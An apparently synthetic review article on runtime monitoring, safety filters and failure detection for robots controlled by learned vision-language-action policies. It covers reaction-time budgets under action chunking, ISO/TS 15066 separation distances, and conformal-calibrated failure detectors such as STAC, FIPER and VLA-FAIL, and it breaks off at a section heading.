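# Runtime monitoring and safety shielding of robots: research since 2024

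## What does a robot's monitor do, and how long does it have?

A runtime monitor is a second system that runs alongside a robot's control program and raises an alarm if something goes wrong while the robot is acting. A safety shield sits between the control program and the motors, and blocks or changes unsafe commands before they take effect. Both practices are older than modern machine learning. They have drawn new interest since about 2024 because the control program is now often a large neural network, and nobody can predict its output in every kitchen or warehouse.

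### Learned policies and action chunks

A policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into actions. Programmers wrote the policies of older factory robots by hand. Researchers now often train policies from demonstrations: people steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements from camera images and joint readings. The most general policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and output robot actions. They usually start from a model that already links pictures and text. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was built from a model based on the language model Llama 2. The π series keeps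 a vision-language model largely unchanged and adds a separate network, the "action expert", for continuous movement.

These policies are capable but brittle. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists what can disrupt them: an object's shape, position or appearance, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, and even irrelevant features of the scene. Designers may not be able to foresee the resulting failures, which is the main argument for monitoring the robot while it works.

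Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot as working in a loop. Sensors measure its body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and new measurements show what happened. In the textbook version, the loop runs many times a second and every action is based on a fresh observation. Large policies are too slow for this, because one pass through the network can take a few tenths of a second, while the motors need a new command every 30 to 50 milliseconds.

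The usual way to make a slow network usable is to have the policy output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before or while the network computes the next one. For example, a policy might predict 50 actions, and the robot might execute the first 8 and discard the rest. For part of every cycle, the robot is therefore following a plan based on old observations.

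### Detecting, correcting and falling back

Keeping a robot safe at runtime involves three jobs: detection, correction and fallback. A runtime monitor detects problems and raises an alarm, but does not change the robot's actions. A safety filter or a shield corrects them. A safety filter changes a proposed continuous action, usually as little as possible, to keep the robot in a safe set of states. A shield, computed from a formal model of the system, blocks or replaces actions that could violate a stated rule. The fallback is to stop, back up or hand over to another controller once a monitor or filter has intervened.

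Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug and someone's elbow moves into its path. A monitor might flag the scene as unusual, and a filter might change the path to avoid the elbow. If no small change is enough, the arm has to fall back on a cruder response, typically stopping, which can itself cause harm.

Kim and colleagues arrange these jobs in two layers. A monitoring layer turns signals from perception, planning and control into estimates of risk, and an intervention layer acts on them through two gates, one that screens whole plans and one that filters individual motor commands. They want several mechanisms because each has limitations. A collision filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife can be dangerous in context, and a language model that could infer it runs too slowly to prevent a collision. The work is a position paper without experiments of its own, but its claim about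 speed can be checked with arithmetic.

The practice of backing up an untrusted system with a trusted one comes from the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to twenty years earlier, in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment and update them while the equipment was running. An unverified high-performance controller does the normal work, alongside a simple safe controller that does little more than halt the system or keep it stable. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft ground-collision system whose backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling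 and then pulling up. The unverified controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. Much of the appeal is that engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch. Adding copies of the complex controller would help less because learned components tend to share faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out in extending the idea from control to perception.

Every Simplex design assumes that the system will switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a failure. For example, a pull-up manoeuvre can't prevent a crash if the aircraft is already too low.

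### Task failure and physical harm

How much time a monitor has depends on what is going wrong. In the running example that Gao and colleagues use, a robot has to find a cup, wash it, and put it in a given place. If it never finds the cup, that is a task failure, but nobody gets hurt, and an alarm that comes a minute late wastes a minute. There is much less time if a person reaches in while an arm is moving a block across a table and the arm strikes the person's hand, because the whole episode lasts about a second. The arm may still put the block where it belongs, and an experimenter who scored only the block's final position would record a success.

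Agia makes a related distinction between two kinds of policy failure. In an erratic failure, the policy's successive plans contradict each other and the robot may collide with things around it. In a failure of progress, the robot stalls or drifts. Agia wants a monitor to catch erratic behaviour fast, but holds that stalled progress needs no immediate intervention. This usefully sorts task failures by urgency, but it does not measure injury. Agia's reported detection rates don't measure injury either, because they count failed runs.

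Contact with a robot does not always cause injury. Industrial robot standards include a mode in which a robot and a person may touch, provided that force and pressure stay under limits set for each part of the body. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, pressed a KUKA arm against a force gauge at five speeds and calculated that, for one screw-tightening job, the arm could move at up to 50 millimetres a second near the head, 100 near the hands or chest, and 200 near the thighs. These speeds are very slow for a robot. An intervention that comes too late to prevent contact can therefore still prevent harm if it slows the arm enough before they touch.

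### The time budget

Two intervals matter, and both start at the first moment a danger could be observed. The time-to-harm runs from that moment to the harm, if nothing intervenes. The response time runs from the same moment until the intervention has taken physical effect. Protection requires that

waiting + computation + decision + actuation + stopping < time-to-harm.

Waiting is the delay until the next camera image or the monitor's next run. Computation is the time the monitor's own model takes. The decision can add more delay, because many designers require two or more suspicious readings in a row so that a single noisy image does not set off an alarm. Actuation is the time the command takes to reach the motors, and stopping time depends on the robot's mechanics. The last intervention time, counted back from the harm, is the latest moment at which a given intervention still works. Researchers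 have only recently begun to measure it for real policies.

The values in this sum should be worst-case times, because a hand can enter the workspace when the computer is at its slowest. Most papers on robot learning report averages, which are the right figures for throughput but not for safety. If the time-to-harm equals the average response time and delays scatter evenly around that average, half of the responses come too late. Engineers of certified machinery settled on worst-case values long ago. Bricher and Müller note that the two main standards for safety-related control systems, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, require worst-case execution times, plus an allowance for hardware faults and communication jitter.

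### Reaction time under action chunks

Action chunks lengthen the waiting term. In a simple example, a robot executes 8 actions from each chunk at 20 actions a second, which takes 0.40 seconds, and the network needs 0.24 seconds to compute a chunk. Execution is blocking (also called synchronous), so the robot takes a picture, waits for the chunk, carries out all 8 actions, and only then takes the next picture.

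Suppose a hand appears just after the camera has taken its picture. The network spends 0.24 seconds processing an image without the hand, and the robot then follows the resulting plan for 0.40 seconds. The next picture includes the hand, but the network needs another 0.24 seconds to process it. The first action that could respond to the hand therefore comes 0.24 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.88 seconds after the hand appeared. If the hand had appeared just before the first picture, the delay would have been 0.24 seconds.

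*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalises this by treating reaction time as a random quantity spread evenly between a best and a worst case, since an event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle. Under blocking execution, the best case is one inference time and the worst is two inference times plus the execution time. In the example, the mean reaction time is 0.56 seconds, and a robot with 0.75 seconds to react to a hazard would still react too late about one time in five.

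The common remedy is asynchronous inference, in which the network computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The robot no longer pauses between chunks. The worst case falls to one inference time plus one execution time, here 0.64 seconds, and the mean falls from 0.56 to 0.44 seconds. Lu and colleagues stress that the average gain is only half of one inference time, whatever the length of the chunk. Executing fewer actions per chunk helps more, but the robot must not run out of actions before the next chunk is ready. With 0.24 seconds of inference and 0.05 seconds per action, the minimum is 5 actions, which gives a worst case of 0.49 seconds.

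That leaves the inference time itself. The policies that Lu and colleagues study start from random noise and refine all the actions in a chunk together, typically in 10 steps, so the first action isn't ready until the last one is. The next few movements need less refinement, because the present situation largely determines them and the network gets them nearly right after a step or two. FASTER therefore finishes the first action in a single step and sends it to the robot at once, while the later actions get more refinement steps. Lu and colleagues tested it with two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on a powerful graphics card (the RTX 4090) and a modest one (the RTX 4060), with the robot taking 30 actions a second and each chunk containing as few actions as feasible. The means below are theirs, and the worst cases follow from their formula and measured latencies.

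| Policy and graphics card | Blocking, mean / worst | Asynchronous, mean / worst | FASTER, mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 170 / 260 ms | 130 / 180 ms | 112 / 162 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 622 / 940 ms | 470 / 637 ms | 372 / 505 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 237 / 361 ms | 180 / 247 ms | 78 / 112 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 799 / 1,199 ms | 600 / 800 ms | 229 / 329 ms |

The choice of graphics card matters at least as much as the algorithm, so a paper's claim that a policy runs "in real time" depends on the card used. The figures also treat latency as constant, but real latency varies, so the true worst cases are longer.

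Lu and colleagues then had a robot arm play table tennis, using a π0.5 policy that they had trained on about 14 minutes of demonstrations. Under blocking execution, the arm did not respond to incoming balls. With FASTER, it began its swing early enough to turn the racket and build up speed. The experiment shows that a few hundred milliseconds can make the difference between a useful reaction and none. It does not show that a quicker policy is safer, because a missed ball is a task failure rather than a safety failure, and a quick reaction can still be wrong.

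In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a robot carry a cube to a plate while a person kept putting a hand in its way. Any contact with the hand counted as a failure of avoidance. All the methods compared used the same π0.5 policy. Under blocking execution, the arm kept following its old plan and ran into the hand, avoiding it in none of 20 attempts. This is unsurprising, because a full chunk was 50 actions at 30 a second, so the arm could take about 2 seconds to respond to the hand.

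They also ran versions that started a new inference after fixed intervals, which show roughly how avoidance depends on reaction time. By the same arithmetic as before, the two shortest intervals give worst-case reaction times of about 0.33 and 0.5 seconds, and the arm avoided the hand in 95% and 90% of attempts. The next interval they tried gives about 1.2 seconds, and the arm never avoided the hand, so it ran out of time somewhere between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds. Speed alone was not enough, though, since DynamicVLA, an existing method that Wu and colleagues also set to replan without pause, never avoided the hand.

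When replanning at the shortest interval, the robot could no longer pick up the cube, even with nothing moving in the scene, because frequent switches between chunks disturbed the fine movements of the grasp. Wu and colleagues added what is in effect a small runtime monitor. Up to 15 times a second, it compares the current image with the one used for the current plan, and two high scores in a row trigger a new inference. With the monitor, the robot picked up the cube and avoided the hand in all 20 attempts. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of more than one in ten, and the monitor was trained on 160 demonstrations per task in which things moved. The design is still promising because the monitor runs on its own clock and can interrupt a chunk halfway, so it doesn't inherit the policy's delay (0.88 seconds in the earlier example), as a monitor that runs only when the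 policy runs would.

### From seconds to metres

For a robot near people, the standards turn response time into a distance. Under what they call speed and separation monitoring, the robot must slow down or stop before a person comes closer than the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, reproduce the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

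S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers during the robot's reaction time, T_r, and stopping time, T_s. S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, which is its speed times T_r, and S_s is its braking distance. The other three terms are margins. C allows for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it, Z_d for error in the measured position of the person, and Z_r for error in the position of the robot. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification uses 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk, so S_h is 1.6 × (T_r + T_s).

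In this example, a robot moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. Under steady braking, it stops in 0.3 seconds, after travelling 0.15 metres. Only the reaction time varies below, and the margins are zero.

| Reaction time | Person covers | Robot covers before braking | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s (fast, separate monitor) | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.49 s (asynchronous, 5 actions) | 1.26 m | 0.49 m | 0.15 m | 1.90 m |
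| 0.64 s (asynchronous, 8 actions) | 1.50 m | 0.64 m | 0.15 m | 2.29 m |
| 0.88 s (blocking, 8 actions) | 1.89 m | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 2.92 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the distance required between a person and the robot. At 0.89 metres, a person can still stand near the robot's table, but 2.92 metres would keep people out of an area the size of a small room, which defeats the purpose of a household helper.

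The last row somewhat overstates the distance for blocking execution, because the simple form of the formula assumes that the robot moves during the whole reaction time, whereas a blocking robot stands still while its network computes. If it holds still in both pauses, it covers 0.40 metres instead of 0.88, and the total comes to about 2.44 metres. That is close to the total for the asynchronous robot with the same chunk, which reacts sooner but keeps moving throughout. Most of the distance comes from the person's walking, and the robot can reduce that part only by reacting sooner or stopping faster.

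Engineers can also use the formula to calculate how fast the robot may move at a given distance from a person. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives this speed limit for steady braking. With a person 2 metres away, a robot that reacts in 0.10 seconds may approach at about 2.1 metres a second, while one with the same brakes that reacts in 0.88 seconds may approach at about 0.4. At 1 metre, the robot with the longer reaction time may not move at all, because the person could cover 1.4 metres before it reacted.

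A reaction time of 0.10 seconds is hard to achieve when a system must recognise people in camera images. Bricher and Müller tested four deep-learning methods for locating a person or parts of a body. They flashed a light bulb in the camera's view and timed how long the robot took to slow to a safe speed. During 300 seconds of testing, the methods' longest delays ranged from 305 milliseconds for one that estimates body pose to 812 milliseconds for one that outlines individual body parts. A person walks 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time. The worst delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, so most of the processing had to run twice. The same effect produces the 0.88 seconds, although Bricher and Müller's system had no action chunks.

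The slowest of the four methods let the robot finish its screw-tightening job fastest, in 22.8 seconds against 27.0 with a standard laser scanner. It located body parts more accurately than the others, to within about 15 centimetres in depth, so it needed a smaller margin Z_d. The crudest method's sideways error alone was 77 centimetres, enough to nearly double the 0.89 metres in the first row above. Latency and position error both add to the distance the robot must keep from a person, so a faster model that locates the person less accurately may bring no benefit. The trials covered only one person and one task, and a maximum observed over five minutes is not a proven upper bound. Bricher and Müller expressly do not present the system as certified.

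The safe distance is even harder to calculate for walking robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a simpler formula from ISO 13855, in which distance equals approach speed times total stopping time, plus a margin for intrusion. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride, so the paper can justify only a distance based on the worst stop measured. If the robot is walking towards the person, their speeds must also be added together.

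ISO/TS 15066 began as a separate specification without the force of a standard. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard, and found that the new edition includes most of the specification as normative text. Part 2 of that edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a separate clause on speed and separation monitoring. However, Hartmann and colleagues list among the standard's exclusions consumer products for the home, service robots that deal with the public, and robots on mobile platforms. Developers hope to use VLAs in these areas, where the formula has no regulatory force but the same physics applies.

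### When the computer is somewhere else

Large policies and large monitors often run on a server, which adds a network to the budget. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, worked out what that does to emergency braking. A vehicle at speed v₀ has an obstacle in front of it at distance s, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate a. During the delay it covers v₀ times the delay, and then it needs v₀²/2a to stop. It avoids the obstacle only if the two together are less than s, and so the delay has to stay below

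s/v₀ − v₀/2a.

Sharma and colleagues call this the reaction-time budget. It has to cover network delay, inference, and the time between the obstacle's first appearance and the detector's first confident detection. For the robot arm above, moving at 1 metre a second towards a fixed object half a metre away, the budget is 0.35 seconds. If the object is nearer than the braking distance, the budget is negative and the arm cannot stop in time, however fast the computer is.

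The tests used the driving simulator CARLA, with a car, a truck and a motorcycle at 20, 40 and 60 miles an hour. One version ran a medium-sized object detector on a small on-board computer, at 95 milliseconds per image. The other ran the largest detector of the same family on a server, at 29 milliseconds per image plus a typical network delay of 22 milliseconds. The network was simulated from real measurements over Wi-Fi and 5G. Despite the network delay, the server version braked earlier and left more room.

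The server version detected obstacles almost 20 metres sooner, but its 44-millisecond speed advantage accounts for only a little over a metre of that at 60 miles an hour. Nearly all of the gain must come from the bigger model, which detected the obstacle when it was still small in the image. Recognising a danger early may therefore matter far more for a monitor than processing each image quickly.

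Sharma and colleagues chose both configurations because their typical delay fitted within the 100 milliseconds between camera images, but here too, the less common delays were dangerous. When they raised the network delay to between 55 and 65 milliseconds, a rare but realistic range in their measurements, the fast-moving truck braked too late to stop safely. With delays that occur less than 1% of the time, trucks were unsafe even at 40 miles an hour. In the on-board computer, a little extra work for the processor raised inference time to between 100 and 150 milliseconds, longer than the gap between images. Images then arrive faster than the computer can process them, and unless it skips some, each one waits longer than the last.

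These results all concern a stationary obstacle on a simulated road, and a robot arm beside a person has much less distance in which to react. One worrying finding also applies to the arm. Sharma and colleagues placed a car, a bicycle and a pedestrian in the path of a vehicle travelling at 40 miles an hour, and the systems detected smaller obstacles later, with the pedestrian detected last.

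## How can a monitor recognise a failure it has never seen?

Examples of failure are hard to get, which makes it difficult to build a monitor the obvious way, by training a classifier on them. Policies learn from demonstrations, and people demonstrate successes. Collecting failures means letting the robot fail, which can endanger the robot and its surroundings, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Nobody can deliberately collect the failures that matter most, in which a person gets hurt. Failures also vary widely. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show six ways a single policy failed to put a square on a peg: it never picked the square up, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted in one of three ways. A classifier trained on some of these may miss the rest.

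In much of the work since 2024, researchers therefore record a few dozen successful runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new run departs from them. The monitor can check whether the policy's inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data, or whether the policy's successive plans contradict each other. Either way, it computes a score at each step and compares it with a threshold. The score doesn't measure how bad a failure would be, so a dropped sponge and a blow to someone's hand can get the same score.

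### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors get their threshold from conformal calibration. Suppose a robot has completed a task 99 times, and its owner will accept false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The owner notes the highest score in each run, sorts the 99 scores, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest.

If the next successful run resembles the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old scores only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a 5% chance. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for n successful runs and a target rate α, which is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The rule is popular because it works for any score, good or bad.

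The rule works less well with few runs. With 20 runs and a 5% target, it picks the 20th smallest score, which is the highest, so a single odd run can set the threshold. With 10 runs, it would need the 11th smallest score, which doesn't exist. The lowest false-alarm bound that 10 runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Several of the experiments below used only 10 runs on their real robots. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. With 20 runs, there is a 12% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

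The bound covers only false alarms on runs like the calibration runs. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Because no failures enter the calculation, the bound doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. It doesn't limit how late an alarm can be either, since an alarm raised after the mug has hit the floor is not a false alarm. The bound also no longer holds if conditions change. If someone moves the camera, for example, the next run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

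### Comparing a policy's plans with each other

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, the starting point for much of this work. One part of Sentinel uses a vision-language model to answer questions about video of the robot. The other part, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), tests whether the policy's successive plans agree.

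The test compares the actions that consecutive chunks predict for the same moments. If a policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes 8 before the next prediction, the last 8 actions of the old chunk overlap with the first 8 of the new one. When the policy is working well, the two sets should roughly match.

Successive chunks can differ even when nothing is wrong, however, because these generative policies draw each chunk at random from a learned distribution. If half of the demonstrators went round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, two successive draws may go opposite ways. STAC therefore compares whole distributions. At each step, it draws a large batch of chunks for the current observation and measures the statistical distance between this batch and the previous one over the period that both cover. It adds that distance to a running total and raises an alarm when the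 total passes a threshold set from successful runs.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 94% of the successes. On a real mobile robot pushing a chair, it caught 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. The alarms came an average of 9.8 seconds into the run. With the vision-language model added, all 10 failures were caught.

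Later work found two weaknesses. The first is that the running total grows with time whatever the robot does. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, because the robot keeps trying until the time limit. Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over a short recent window, and concluded that the totals separate failed runs from successful ones mainly by their length. Xu and colleagues saw the effect in simulation, where STAC's alarms generally came after an average successful run would have finished.

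The second weakness is computation time. Agia and colleagues call the computation negligible because a graphics card can draw the batch in parallel. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step when drawing 256 chunks a step on an A6000 card, and left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it was too slow. In Wu and colleagues' hand-avoidance experiment, a robot that could take about 1.2 seconds to react never avoided the hand.

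### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

Xu and colleagues' own monitor, FAIL-Detect, draws no extra actions. They tried a range of scores and got the most consistent results from one they call logpZO. It uses a flow model, a network that learns a smooth transformation between two distributions. Here, the network learns to turn observations from successful runs (image features and robot joint readings) into noise that follows a standard bell curve. A familiar observation ends up near the centre, while an unfamiliar one tends to end up far out. The score is the squared distance from the centre. logpZO took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC on the same card.

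FAIL-Detect also lets the threshold vary over the run. Scores rise and fall as a task moves from reaching to grasping to placing, so a threshold that follows the average successful run, plus a margin, can be tighter than a constant one. The conformal bound still holds if the margin is calibrated on each run as a whole. But a varying threshold requires runs to reach each stage at roughly the same time.

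The tests covered four simulated tasks, with about 2,000 runs each. They also covered two real tasks on a two-armed Franka robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, with 50 runs per setting. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures use whichever score did best in each setting, so accuracy would probably be somewhat lower if the score had to be chosen in advance.

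The alarms made sense to a human observer. Scores jumped when the square slipped out of the gripper, when a hammer fell as one arm passed it to the other, and when a fold went wrong. This is useful for diagnosis, but in these cases the monitor detected a failure that was already happening. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

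RC-NF (robot-conditioned normalizing flow) takes a similar approach. According to *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), it learns a flow model of successful demonstrations and needs no examples of failure, but it depends on a separate vision system to pick out the objects in the scene. That system's mistakes and delay therefore affect the monitor too.

### Requiring both signals

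Römer and colleagues built FIPER on the idea that in real failures, the scene is unfamiliar and the policy hesitates at the same time, for several steps in a row. An unfamiliar scene alone may be harmless, and a policy may hesitate briefly in a run that goes well.

The novelty score comes from random network distillation. This method freezes a small network with random weights, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network learns to match the first only on observations like those in its training data, so a large mismatch indicates an unfamiliar observation. Both networks receive the policy's own image features instead of raw pixels, so the score reflects the information the policy acts on.

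The second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how scattered the policy's possible plans are. For each future step, FIPER divides the range of positions into cells and computes the entropy of the plans' distribution over them, then adds up the results. Variance would be misleading here because it can be high even when each plan is clear, as when 20 sampled plans split evenly into two tight bundles, one passing an obstacle on the left and one on the right. At a step where each bundle occupies one cell, the entropy is 0.69, compared with 2.30 if the 20 plans were spread evenly over ten cells.

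FIPER sums both scores over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The conformal bound still holds, because the combined alarm can't go off more often than an alarm based on either score alone.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. For training and calibration, they used 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task. The table gives averages over all five tasks. Detection time is given as a share of the longest permitted run and covers only the failures that the monitor caught.

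| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Simple time-varying | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, time-varying | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Either score is high | Simple time-varying | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

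FIPER's headline results, in the first row, use a simple time-varying threshold. The false-alarm bound does not apply to this threshold because it is calibrated for each moment separately instead of for the whole run, and about a third of successful runs set off an alarm. With the thresholds covered by the bound, FIPER missed between 28% and 41% of failures, and its alarms came almost halfway through the permitted time. False alarms still exceeded the target rates of 1% to 10%, probably because the test included successes in altered conditions.

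Römer and colleagues suggest the "either" rule for settings where a failure could hurt someone. The last two rows show how serious the drawback would be. In the last row, the monitor catches every failure by raising an alarm at the start of nearly every run. To expose this behaviour, Römer and colleagues propose a measure that gives less credit for later detections and also counts false alarms. A monitor that always raised an alarm immediately would score 0.50. FIPER scores 0.65 and FAIL-Detect's logpZO scores 0.60, so the field has made modest progress on this measure.

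Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the set-up. Agia and colleagues reported balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Römer and colleagues took their altered test cases from the same data and got 71% for both STAC and FIPER, though FIPER raised its alarms earlier. Römer and colleagues used one window length and threshold type per method for all tasks and averaged over ten target rates, while Agia and colleagues used a single target rate.

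### Monitoring a large policy cheaply

These experiments used fairly small policies, each trained for one task. Sampling dozens of extra action chunks is much harder with a vision-language-action model, which may need a tenth of a second to produce one. Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL to use only what such a model already computes, plus at most one extra pass through the network. It calculates a novelty score and a consistency score, and raises an alarm if either is too high.

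The novelty score is the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD). Just before a VLA outputs its actions, it holds one list of numbers, a feature vector, for each action in the chunk. Before deployment, Seligmann and colleagues run the policy over its fine-tuning data and record the mean μ_s and the covariance matrix Σ_s of the feature vectors at each position s in the chunk. At runtime, the score for an observation o is

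LLMD = max over s of (f_s(o) − μ_s)ᵀ (Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (f_s(o) − μ_s).

Here f_s(o) is the current feature vector at position s, and λI is a tiny correction that keeps the matrix invertible. The formula gives a squared distance measured in units of normal variation, so a shift of a given size raises the score more in a feature that rarely varies than in one that usually varies a lot. Because the score is the maximum over all positions, a single unusual position can make it high.

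These policies start from random noise, which changes the features even when the scene stays the same. VLA-FAIL therefore uses the same noise every time it computes the score. Fixing the noise matters more than the choice of distance. When Seligmann and colleagues applied FIPER's and FAIL-Detect's novelty measures to the same fixed-noise features, the measures did about as well on average as LLMD. With features from ordinary random noise, FIPER's measure did much worse on one of the two policies.

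The consistency score, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares the one chunk that the policy has just produced with the one before it. The policy predicts H actions and the robot executes R of them, so H − R overlap. The raw disagreement is

raw_t = (1/D) Σ_d (1/v_d) × (1/(H − R)) Σ_i |a_old(R + i, d) − a_new(i, d)|.

The inner sum runs over the overlapping actions and the outer sum over the D = 3 coordinates of the gripper's position. The term v_d is the distance between the extreme positions in the overlapping part of the new chunk, with a minimum value that keeps the score from becoming too large when the robot stands still. Dividing by v_d scales the disagreement to the size of the movement, because a mismatch that would ruin a delicate grasp hardly matters in a long sweep. A disagreement of 1 centimetre counts as 0.5 if the arm is moving 2 centimetres, and as 0.05 if it is moving 20.

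Since a single change of plan is normal, VLA-FAIL smooths the result:

ACC_t = 0.9 × ACC_(t−1) + 0.1 × raw_t.

The smoothing improves accuracy but delays the alarm. After a lasting jump in disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven readings to rise halfway to its new level, or about two and a half seconds if the policy produces a chunk every 0.4 seconds. LLMD needs no smoothing and usually reacts earlier, though less accurately.

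Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real manipulation tasks with about 80 runs each, and on a large simulated benchmark. To compare monitors without depending on one choice of threshold, they introduced a metric that combines precision, recall and detection time. Precision is the share of runs with an alarm that fail, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. For each failed run, the penalised detection time is the moment of the first alarm as a fraction of the maximum run length, or 1 if there was no alarm, so low recall raises the average. If a monitor raises alarms at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three failed runs and misses a fourth, the average is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

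Lowering the threshold brings earlier alarms but also more false ones, so precision usually falls. The metric, AUCPDT, is the area under the curve of penalised detection time against precision, using only the thresholds that give the best trade-offs, and a lower score is better. The area starts at the precision a monitor would get by flagging every run, which equals the policy's failure rate. If a policy fails 80% of the time, even a useless monitor cannot score above 0.2, so scores can be compared only between monitors tested on the same task and policy.

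The metric also needs no label for the moment when a run went wrong. This saves much work and avoids arbitrary choices, because a policy may drop an object and then pick it up again. But a monitor can score well even if its alarm comes after the failure. An alarm at time 0.3 gets the same score whether the object is dropped at 0.1 or at 0.5.

By this measure, VLA-FAIL was among the best three of the six monitors compared on nearly every task, although each of its two scores was weak in some cases when used alone. It wasn't always the best. On the simulated benchmark with π0.5, FIPER's entropy score averaged 0.43 and VLA-FAIL averaged 0.47. With X-VLA the order was reversed, with FIPER's entropy score at 0.20 and VLA-FAIL at 0.18.

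The next table is more useful for picking a threshold. It shows the results on the real robot with a 5% false-alarm target for each score and 20 calibration runs. The table omits a sixth task, stacking cups, because Seligmann and colleagues print identical figures for both policies, which looks like a copying error.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught / false alarms | π0.5: failures caught / false alarms |
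|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% / 0% | 82% / 14% |
| Drawer | 96% / 7% | 69% / 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% / 14% | 89% / 12% |
| Stack T | 89% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Mixer | 92% / 17% | 33% / 0% |

With the same false-alarm target, the same monitor caught between a third and all of the failures. False alarms reached 33% for π0.5 on the drawer task. Combining two alarms, each with a 5% target, can double the rate to 10%, but this explains only part of the excess, since ACC alone flagged a quarter of the successes. With 20 calibration runs, a threshold can be badly off by chance. Some of the percentages also rest on very few runs. For X-VLA on the mixer task, only about six successful runs remained after calibration, so the 17% rate represents a single false alarm.

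VLA-FAIL's clearest advantage is that it adds little computation time. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, it lengthened X-VLA's computation from 136 to 139 milliseconds and π0.5's from 77 to 78. It also needs a one-time preparation of the means and covariances, which took a little over an hour for one task.

The three competing methods in the main comparison were STAC, FIPER's entropy score and a third that measures how well the policy's own training objective fits its chosen actions. Each used 32 samples per step, roughly the smallest number in the original STAC and FIPER experiments, and none could run in real time with these policies. On a working robot, a monitor that slow would either fall behind or delay the policy, and a delayed policy can drift into situations it was not trained for. Seligmann and colleagues therefore evaluated the methods on replays of recorded runs, which shows how informative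 their scores are when speed doesn't matter.

### Using actions alone

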